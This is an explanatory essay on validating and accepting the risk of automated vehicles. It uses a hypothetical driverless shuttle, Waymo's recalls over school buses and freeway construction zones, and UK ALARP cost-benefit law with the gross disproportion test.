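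If we are 80% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version still needs more miles than the old one did. The remaining 20% includes the possibility that the old version is safe and the new one is not, which the old version's record cannot make less likely. Driving the old version much further eventually increases the miles the new one needs, because as it becomes clearer that the old version is safe, any danger in the new one is more likely to have come from the update.

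The same reasoning applies to a new city. Waymo's record includes almost no driving in snow because none of its five areas gets much. Analysts also see it as a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The analysis excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Crashes at freeway speeds are more likely to be severe, so the rates from city streets are a poor basis for predicting freeway deaths.

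### Reducing the amount of driving

Road testing is practical for some driver-assistance systems. In an example from ISO 21448, an automatic emergency brake should brake unnecessarily no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Such collisions are frequent enough for developers to test this on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that the same calculation gives infeasibly long test distances for more highly automated cars. However, for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, the draft technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests about as much test driving as for current driver-assistance systems. That would be easier to carry out, but it would not demonstrate a much lower accident rate.

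In simulation, developers can make rare situations artificially common and correct for it afterwards, as Boeing did with rare failures. Engineers call this importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van into low sun once per million miles of the shuttle's driving. If the shuttle avoids a collision in 3,000 independent simulations of this, the developers can be 95% confident that it would hit the pedestrian less than 1 time in 1,000:

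10⁻⁶ situations per mile × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ collisions per mile

The 3,000 simulations replace 3 billion miles of driving for this one hazard. But if the situation occurs ten times as often as assumed, the shuttle could have ten times as many collisions. The result also depends on whether simulated sunlight affects the detector as real sunlight would. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, but simulated miles are equivalent to road miles only if the simulation reproduces everything that matters.

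Developers can also learn more from each mile driven. When a test driver or a safety monitor intervenes, nobody sees whether there would otherwise have been a crash. Salako and Muhammad describe studies that use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened, in some cases modelling how other road users would have reacted. This lets developers use near misses as evidence, although the result depends on the model. Counting how often drivers take over is less useful. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers helpful for planning tests but advise against basing safety decisions on it directly.

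*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* assessed the known ways of reducing test driving, including whether their savings could be quantified and what could invalidate their results. Several methods were promising, but all had substantial gaps or other shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. A simulation includes only the situations its developers have modelled, so they still need road driving to discover others.

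## Comparing the figure with an acceptable level

After the correction for failures that share a cause, the shuttle's fault tree gave one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million miles. Suppose this figure is exactly right. If one in ten of these collisions is fatal, the shuttle kills one pedestrian per billion miles, and a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year kills one every ten years on average. Even with the risk known exactly, the shuttle can pass one acceptance criterion and fail another.

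### Four acceptance criteria

A fixed numerical target sets a maximum frequency of harm without comparing the system with any alternative. Aviation, for example, limits each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a regulator allowed 10⁻⁹ pedestrian collisions per mile, the shuttle would exceed that limit by a factor of ten.

French railway engineers use a comparative criterion called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which requires a new rail system to be at least as safe as an equivalent system already in service. Because the comparison covers the whole system, designers may accept more risk in one part if they reduce it elsewhere. Whether the shuttle met the criterion would depend on what it replaced. It would probably fail against a railway like London's Docklands line, where barriers keep people off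 the tracks.

The European railway standard EN 50126 also describes a criterion based on natural mortality. Children between 5 and 15 have the lowest death rate from natural causes, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year in developed countries. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ per person per year, because the standard assumes that up to 20 such systems may endanger the same person. If 200,000 people live along the shuttle's routes, their average risk is 0.1 deaths a year divided by 200,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person per year. That is a twentieth of the limit, though people who cross the routes every day face a higher risk.

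Positive risk balance requires an automated system to cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a German government ethics commission, which decided in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles was justifiable only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The US has about one road death per 74 million miles, and about 19% of the dead are pedestrians, so human drivers kill roughly one pedestrian per 390 million miles. The shuttle is about two and a half times safer, measured by pedestrian deaths per mile.

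Positive risk balance is much less strict than the natural-mortality limit. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, in a population of about 340 million, a rate 12 times the limit. If automated cars halved that rate, it would still be six times the limit.

The two criteria also give different results when a fleet grows. If the shuttles drove 20 times as far in the same town, their death rate per mile would stay the same, but the average risk to each resident would reach the natural-mortality limit. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman prefers to count deaths per head of population, because cheap automated rides could lead people to travel further or give up safer public transport.

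Positive risk balance also does not specify how much safer a machine should be than people. Koopman and Widen cite Kalra and Groves, who argued in 2017 for deploying cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that cars four to five times as safe might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

### Building a human benchmark

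To apply positive risk balance, analysts need to know how much harm people would cause if they did the same driving. They divide the automated vehicle's miles by type of road, weather and other conditions, and weight the human crash rates accordingly:

benchmark = sum over all conditions of (share of the vehicle's miles × human crash rate)

In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Suppose people have 1 injury crash per million miles on safe roads and 5 on dangerous ones, and drive equally on both, so that their average is 3. If the shuttle does 80% of its driving on safe roads, its benchmark is:

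0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8

A shuttle with 2 injury crashes per million miles would have a crash rate a third lower than the average driver's, but 11% higher than that of people driving the same mix of roads.

The result also depends on which vehicles are compared. Suppose that over some distance people in ordinary cars have 100 crashes, people in new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80, and a computer driving the same new cars has 90. The automated cars have 10% fewer crashes than ordinary cars, but 12.5% more than the same new cars driven by people. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment, although the cars still did much better than the average US vehicle. A regulator should compare automated cars with the existing fleet to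 learn whether roads will become safer, and with the same cars driven by people to learn whether the automation itself helps.

Analysts must also decide which drivers to include. Suppose drunk drivers drive 2% of all miles but cause 30% of deaths. Leaving them out lowers the benchmark death rate per mile to 0.70/0.98, or about 71% of the overall average. A car with a death rate 20% below the overall average would still be about 12% more dangerous than the average sober driver. Koopman also imagines a city in which every car drives as well as a licensed 18-year-old. Society accepts such drivers individually, but the city's roads could become more dangerous because most of today's drivers are older and safer.

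Police records leave out many crashes involving human drivers, so the benchmark also depends on how analysts correct for underreporting, as Waymo does for injury crashes. Companies can also improve their figures by leaving out crashes that were not their car's fault. But a robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason might have twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers without being to blame for any of them. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated cars to do better than people both on the crashes they cause and on all crashes.

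The benchmark also depends on the year and the country. Kalra and Paddock used the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, while the newer figure of one death per 74 million miles is 1.35 per 100 million. A car with a rate of 1.2 would fail the older benchmark but pass the newer one, only because American roads had become more dangerous. In the UK, with one death per 192 million miles, the car's rate would be more than twice the benchmark. A safety margin of ten times or more would make many of these choices unimportant, but it is a stricter requirement than positive risk balance.

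### What a lower total can hide

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Design A in the invented figures below has this effect. Design B is constrained not to increase pedestrian deaths, so it benefits vehicle occupants less than design A does.

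| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 85 | 20 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 55 |

Design A has the fewest total deaths, but it doubles the danger to pedestrians, who may never ride in the cars. Design B leaves neither group worse off but results in five more deaths a year than design A. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce net safety, but they expect many people to care about who is harmed as well as how much harm there is. Someone who gives every death equal weight will still prefer design A.

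A low total can also include driving that would be negligent in a human. A good average does not excuse a computer that runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, just as 40 years of careful driving would not excuse a person. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they want the manufacturer held responsible in such a case. This is a strong argument about liability after a crash but a weaker one about whether to allow the cars at all, since a court could punish the manufacturer while a regulator let the fleet keep running.

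Breaking traffic rules raises a similar problem. One manufacturer had to recall cars programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen argue that such a design would be unacceptable even if a study showed that it prevented rear-end collisions and improved net safety. Other dangers do not appear in crash counts. A car that stops in the road when it cannot interpret a situation may avoid a crash but delay a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work.

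Koopman and Widen therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, rather than as minimising total risk. Positive risk balance becomes one of these constraints. Others forbid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, allow almost no negligent driving, and require competent defensive driving and compliance with industry safety standards. Koopman and Widen also want regulators to judge the risk of each behaviour separately and to consider ethical questions such as who is accountable. A very good result on one constraint cannot make up for failing another. Koopman compares the constraints to air and water, since a person needs both and extra air is no substitute for water.

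### Waymo, school buses and closed freeways

Waymo's cars have a good average safety record, but they repeatedly passed stopped school buses. US drivers must normally stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road.

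Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

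The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had at least two dozen such violations in Austin. By the same reasoning as for collision-free miles, 24 passes without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 1 in 8 passes, with 95% confidence.

Violations continued after the update. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. In all, six vehicles passed the bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations it was reviewing had happened afterwards. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since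 March.

Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's safety chief, who said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the school district reduced the number. To check Waymo's claim, analysts would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. If Waymo's cars committed about 50 violations a year, their rate would be worse than that of those human drivers only if they made up less than about 0.5% of encounters.

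NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. In six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past signs closing a ramp. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

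On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

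Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers 11 entries into closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three of these happened after Waymo had tried to prevent them by limiting where its cars could drive. The other recall followed a collision in May. A car stopped at a police officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the traffic cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle.

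These events support Koopman and Widen's claim that an average can hide dangerous patterns. The school-bus and construction-zone problems had caused no crashes, so they could not show up in crash rates. Regulators reacted to specific behaviour, as Koopman and Widen say they usually do. But Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so the freeway ban did not override a good average for them. Waymo's cars have also injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to, so there is no evidence that they have shifted risk onto pedestrians as design A does. The risk to road workers is less clear, because the June recall filing does not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in construction zones.

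### The cost of delay and the need for priorities

Waiting for a car that meets every constraint can also lead to deaths. In the invented example, each year without design A means 65 more vehicle occupant deaths and 15 fewer pedestrian deaths. If automated cars did a tenth of US driving at half the human death rate, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Kalra and Groves argued on these grounds against waiting for nearly perfect cars. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, takes a similar view. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety.

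The argument depends on knowing that the cars are safer on average. Koopman and Widen point out that developers cannot measure death rates early in deployment, and that Uber's test car killed someone much sooner than human death rates would have suggested. Releasing immature cars to improve them also puts people at risk now to benefit others later. A good record may not last, because one faulty update can reach a whole fleet at once, as happened with Waymo's school-bus fault.

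The harm from delay also depends on how much driving it affects. Suppose the freeway suspension shifted a million miles a week from Waymo's cars to human drivers. At one death per 74 million miles, the suspension would take about 17 months to cause one extra death, even if Waymo's cars would never have killed anyone. The harm from delay is therefore a much stronger argument against keeping a proven system off all roads for years than against suspending one company's freeway service while it fixes a known fault. Waymo corrected the school-bus software without taking its cars out of service.

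A list of constraints also needs an order of priority. Waymo's cars were following a sensible rule against obstructing buses when they broke the more important rule to stay stopped for children. In the construction zones, the software sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's remedies for both problems included changing these priorities. Koopman allows justified exceptions to road rules, such as making room for an ambulance, but engineers must decide in advance which ones the software may make.

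Constraints also need numerical limits. Koopman and Widen want negligent driving to be "vanishingly small", which a tester cannot check without a number. Checking a limit for one group takes more evidence than checking a limit on the total. Showing with 95% confidence that a car kills fewer people than human drivers takes about 220 million miles without a death, but showing the same for pedestrians alone takes about 1.2 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Checking many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If a car is exactly as safe as human drivers for 20 groups, and each group has an independent 5% chance of appearing worse off, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

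Limits on behaviour can be much easier to check than limits on deaths. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. At 3,000 a week, collecting 30,000 encounters would take ten weeks. Regulators could detect some dangerous patterns long before they had enough data on deaths.

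Once a car meets every constraint, Koopman sees no reason to delay its release for further improvement. By contrast, the British ALARP principle can require further safety measures even after a system has met its numerical target.

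## When further risk reduction may stop

Under British law, the duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) ends only when the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Developers usually reach that point because each further reduction in risk tends to cost more than the last. Trimming the hedges at a blind corner might cost the shuttle's operator a few hundred pounds a year, while another sensor for every vehicle might cost millions and prevent only some of the remaining collisions.

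### From a mine roof to current guidance

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". He held that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk in place only after showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

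The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 later required employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE applies the same tests to this phrase as to ALARP and still treats *Edwards* as the key case. HSE counts the costs of installing, operating and maintaining a measure, plus any lost productivity, minus any savings. It ignores whether the company can afford the measure, so a start-up with ten shuttles has the same duty as a large manufacturer.

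The word "grossly" has a disputed legal basis. SHP Online, a publication for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 Act. In the 2011 Supreme Court case *Quantum v Baker*, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding, according to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton. The taskforce recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate to the risk. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) notes that this test is substantively the same as one his law firm had submitted.

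The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) set out a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, with any changes final by the end of 2026. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, used the gross disproportion test in its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

### Three bands of risk

British regulators also sort risks into three bands. An unacceptable risk is one that society would not normally accept, whatever its benefits. Society will live with a tolerable risk to secure a benefit, as long as the people responsible keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A broadly acceptable risk is comparable with the ordinary risks of daily life, such as crossing a road. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* puts the upper limit of this band, for a member of the public, at a one-in-a-million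 chance of death per year from a work activity.

ONR explains that the legal ALARP duty is separate from the bands, although people often assume it applies only in the middle one, partly because diagrams sometimes label that band the "ALARP region". A risk can be unacceptable even after an operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure. An operator can also break the law while its risk is broadly acceptable, by leaving out a cheap and effective measure. The bands mainly help regulators decide where to focus, and regulators seldom press for improvements in the lowest band.

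The shuttle's average risk to residents, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person per year, is broadly acceptable, but the operator must still fit a sensor if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The average is also not enough on its own, because HSE assesses risk for hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. Someone who crosses the shuttle's routes more often and so has ten times the average risk faces 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is above the broadly acceptable band.

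The taskforce proposed that regulators treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. That would bring the law closer to the common misreading. The government chose to ask an expert panel to define the bands for the nuclear sector by June 2026. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an assessment that the definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

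### The test as a formula

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and compares the result with a disproportion factor. The same test can be written as:

adopt the measure unless *C* > *F* × *B*

Here *C* is the cost of the measure, *F* is the disproportion factor, and *B* is the harm avoided multiplied by the value placed on it.

The official value of avoiding a death has risen. The checklist uses £1,336,800, in 2003 prices. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of the newer figure represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost production. An injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week is valued at £45,600.

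No court has set a value for *F*, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual rules of thumb come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, HSE's former director general, suggested different factors for workers and the public.

Suppose a new sensor would halve the shuttle fleet's collisions with pedestrians. At the fleet's rate of one collision a year, the sensor would avoid five over ten years. With an illustrative value of £2 million per collision and a disproportion factor of 3, the calculation is:

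*B* = 5 × £2 million = £10 million

*F* × *B* = 3 × £10 million = £30 million

The operator must fit the sensor if it costs up to £30 million, so a £20 million sensor is required even though it costs twice the value of the harm it avoids. A second sensor at the same price might halve the remaining collisions, but that would prevent only 2.5 collisions over ten years, avoiding harm valued at £5 million. The limit for the second sensor would therefore be £15 million, and the operator could decline to fit it.

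The factor of 3 is Locke's figure for workers. His figures for the public are lower or higher, depending on the risk:

| People at risk | Disproportion factor | Highest cost at which the first sensor is required |
|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | About 2 | £20 million |
| Workers | Up to 3 | £30 million |
| Public, high risk | About 10 | £100 million |

The value placed on each collision can matter more than the choice of factor. The example's £2 million per collision is close to HSE's value for a death, so it in effect treats every collision as fatal. If only one in ten were fatal and the others were valued at £45,600 each, avoiding five collisions would be worth about £1.3 million. Even with a factor of 10, the spending limit would be about £13 million, and the operator could decline to buy the £20 million sensor.

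Probability has an equally large effect. The checklist describes a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm comes to £9,283 at 2003 values. With a factor of 10, it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people as "obviously proportionate", which holds only if the explosion is likely enough. At the chemical plant's probability and the current value of a death, the limit for 150 deaths would be about £850,000.

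Analysts may also discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight than immediate ones. HSE uses a lower rate for safety benefits (1.5% a year) than for costs (3.5%), because people value safety more as they grow richer. If the sensor's £10 million benefit arrives evenly over ten years, it is worth about £9.2 million today. The limit falls from £30 million to about £27.7 million, so the £20 million sensor is still required.

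When several measures pass the test, HSE expects the operator to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. Suppose a £5 million sensor would avoid four of the ten expected collisions, and the £20 million sensor would avoid five. Both pass when compared with the present situation, so the operator must buy the £20 million sensor. But if the operator had already fitted the cheaper sensor, the better one would avoid only one more collision. The limit on required spending would then be £6 million, so the operator could refuse to upgrade. HSE accepts that an existing plant may lawfully remain riskier than a new one, partly because adding equipment later can cost more.

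### Good practice before calculation

Most ALARP decisions involve no such calculation. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that regulators accept as sufficient in similar circumstances. Inspectors may find these controls in official codes, regulators' guidance or industry standards. A practice does not qualify merely because every company in an industry follows it, and HSE expects companies to keep up with new technology.

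ONR describes the gross disproportion test as primarily qualitative. The operator should explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do so. A cost-benefit analysis can support this explanation but cannot replace it. The analysis also cannot justify accepting an intolerable risk, using poor engineering or replacing good practice with something less effective. If good practice for driverless shuttles came to include both cameras and radar, an operator could not use a cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving out the radar.

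For new technology, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats good practice as only a starting point, and the operator then needs a more detailed argument. Operators of driverless shuttles have little established practice to draw on, so they may depend more on estimates of cost and benefit.

HSE expects operators to test how far their conclusions depend on uncertain inputs. If an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, a cost that exceeds the limit by a smaller factor is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. A £40 million sensor would exceed the £30 million limit by a third, so the operator would need further arguments or deliberately cautious estimates to justify refusing it.

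The taskforce thinks regulators and operators rely too much on qualitative arguments and too little on cost-benefit analysis. It found that good practice had become a "ratchet", in which each improvement was then expected of the next plant. In one case, inspectors questioned how a reactor design handled spent fuel. One alternative would have required a 230-metre ramp and, in effect, a redesign of the whole site. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. The case is evidence that qualitative judgement can go wrong, but it doesn't show that a calculation would have settled the dispute sooner.

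### Rules that give cost a different role

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The phrase does not mention cost, so on a strict reading developers would have to fit a £200 million sensor if it worked and reduced the risk. The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate legislation, so a shuttle's developers would not normally have to meet Article 9 directly.

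The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this wording to European rules for medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation defines it as reducing risk without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. Under a similar rule, the shuttle's developers could reject a detector because it braked so often that standing passengers fell, but not because it was expensive. The Commission's draft left out this definition.

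Manufacturers had already found it hard to ignore cost. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard for medical devices that treated "as far as possible" like ALARP, and a 2012 European version excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. One consultancy advised its clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a strict rule can encourage companies to decide where to stop without justifying the decision. Their evidence covers how companies responded but doesn't show whether devices became more or less safe.

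US negligence law gives cost more weight than ALARP does. Under the test Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. That amounts to a disproportion factor of 1, so the shuttle's operator would not be negligent for not installing a £20 million sensor with a £10 million benefit. Courts do not always apply the formula, and many ask more generally what a reasonable person would have done.

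US radiation rules have combined fixed dose limits with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation safety practice* (Los Angeles Times, July 2026) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had proposed to drop this duty but keep the limits, with facilities required to take stronger precautions as doses approached them. In *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (Federal News Network, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a 55 mph road to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, an instruction that drivers, police and courts would all interpret differently. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could in some cases allow higher doses, though still below the limit.

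### Reasons for a stopping rule

Without some stopping point, developers could never finish reducing risk, because they could always add another sensor or lower the shuttle's speed. They could eliminate its collisions only by not running it, and passengers might then travel in more dangerous ways.

Money spent on one safety measure also can't be spent on others. The second £20 million sensor would cost £8 million for each collision it avoided. If new pedestrian crossings could prevent collisions for £1 million per collision, the same £20 million would prevent 20 collisions instead of 2.5. This argument is strongest for a public transport authority that would build the crossings, and weaker for a private company that would keep the savings as profit.

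Safety measures can create new dangers. An extra sensor, for example, might make the shuttle brake for shadows. HSE advises against a measure if the risks it introduces outweigh those it prevents, even after the operator has controlled both. Extra work on very small risks also takes time away from larger ones. In a 2025 statement to the nuclear sector, the UK government asked operators and regulators to record when further measures would bring only marginal benefit, and then move on.

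These reasons justify stopping risk reduction at some point, but they do not determine how large the disproportion factor should be. HSE defends a higher factor for higher risks partly because it compensates for imprecise estimates of costs and benefits. HSE also notes that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely accidents with severe consequences.

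## Where the stopping rule fails for learned systems

The shuttle's operator had to buy the £20 million sensor because the analysis predicted one collision a year. That prediction assumes that the backup brake fails in 1 in 10 of the cases the detector misses, giving 10⁻⁸ collisions per mile. If the two failures were independent, the rate would be 10⁻⁹ and the sensor would avoid only half a collision in ten years:

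*B* = 0.5 × £2 million = £1 million

*F* × *B* = 3 × £1 million = £3 million

The sensor now costs nearly seven times the limit, so the operator may refuse it. One assumption about the brake has reversed the verdict.

### The benefit is itself a risk estimate

The verdict changes if the brake fails in more than about 1 in 15 of the cases the detector misses. The developers would need about 44 such cases, with the brake stopping the shuttle in every one, to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is lower than that. The detector misses a pedestrian in the shuttle's way about once in 10 million miles, so the fleet would take more than four years to collect those cases, and each would put a pedestrian in danger. The developers could instead test the brake on a dry track with the detector switched off, but if real misses happen mostly in heavy rain, those tests would not measure how often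 the brake fails in real misses.

The usual remedy is to vary the uncertain inputs, as HSE expects, and it works well here. The brake's failure rate could be wrong by a factor of 10, and the sensor exceeds the limit by only a factor of 7, so the operator has no compelling reason to refuse it. However, the remedy requires a believable range for each input. In the ammonia exercise, some of the teams' accident frequencies differed by more than a factor of 10,000. With a range that wide, an operator could hardly refuse any measure.

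In 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London, and 31 people died in the resulting collision. The railway had earlier rejected an automatic protection system that should have prevented the accident, partly because its estimated cost was 3.1 times its benefit. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, calls that ratio trivial compared with the possible error. The estimate relied on adjusted average data, but this signal stood on a curve just beyond a low bridge, and equipment for electrifying another track partly hid it. Nobody could say how much these features raised the risk.

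The public inquiry nevertheless considered the analysis sound. One accident cannot show that an estimated average was wrong, and Miller accepts that its timing might have been chance. The known problems with the signal are better evidence against relying on the ratio. Even if the ratio was right, the verdict depended on the choice of disproportion factor, because 3.1 exceeds Locke's factor of 2 for low risks to the public but is well below his factor of 10 for high risks.

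An operator can also spend money to improve the estimate. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, in *Interpreting ALARP* (2013), distinguish lowering a risk from gaining confidence in its assessment, and suggest weighing the costs of the two against each other. Testing the shuttle's brake in heavy rain would not by itself make any pedestrian safer, but the results could settle whether to spend £20 million.

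They also report no consensus on whether ALARP decisions should use the expected risk or the worst case. If the operator thinks rates of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ are equally likely, the expected rate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ and the spending limit is £16.5 million, so the operator may refuse the sensor. If the decision uses the worst case, the limit is £30 million and the operator must buy it.

### Hazards taken one at a time

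Menon and colleagues found a common argument in safety cases from several industries that the system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. The people who use this argument rarely justify it, and it can fail in several ways.

Some measures reduce several risks at once. Suppose a better simulator costs £6 million and would avoid £1 million of harm from each of three hazards: collisions, falls during hard braking and injuries from doors. With a disproportion factor of 3, the spending limit for each hazard is £3 million, so an operator who assesses the hazards separately will reject the simulator. If the operator assesses them together, the limit is £9 million and the operator must buy it.

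Reducing one risk can also increase another. Menon and colleagues give the example of a submarine, where a fire protection measure may increase the risk of drowning. Similarly, earlier braking on the shuttle would prevent collisions but make standing passengers fall more often.

Protections against several hazards may depend on the same limited resource, such as a remote worker's attention. One worker might easily help a single shuttle that cannot interpret a scene, but if 50 shuttles needed help at once in a sudden downpour, the worker would be little protection for any of them. Common-cause failures can also defeat several protections at once. If a hazard is missing from the analysis, the operator never asks whether a measure against it would be worthwhile.

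These problems get worse when different companies supply the parts. A detector supplier and a brake supplier could each show that its own product is ALARP without considering how rain affects both products. Menon and colleagues describe a military example in which more realistic training raises the risk during training but lowers it during operations. A contractor responsible only for training would have a reason to make the training less realistic, even if that raised the total risk.

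The best reply is to apply the test to whole designs. An operator would then reject a design if another had a lower total risk and any extra cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This deals with shared costs and conflicting measures, but it relies on an estimate of total risk. Analysts estimate total risk less reliably than they rank individual causes, and their estimate leaves out hazards that nobody has listed.

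### A different design instead of a better detector

Diminishing returns show only that one way of improving a system is becoming expensive. After fitting the first sensor, the shuttle's operator could refuse the second because it cost £20 million, above the £15 million limit. But if slowing down beside parked vans would prevent four of the five remaining collisions and cost £10 million in longer journeys over ten years, the operator would have to adopt that measure, because its limit would be £24 million.

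In Nagao and Machida's experiments, a second object detector of a different design helped about as much as four extra cameras. A team that considered only extra cameras might stop because each one helped too little, without working out what a second detector would cost.

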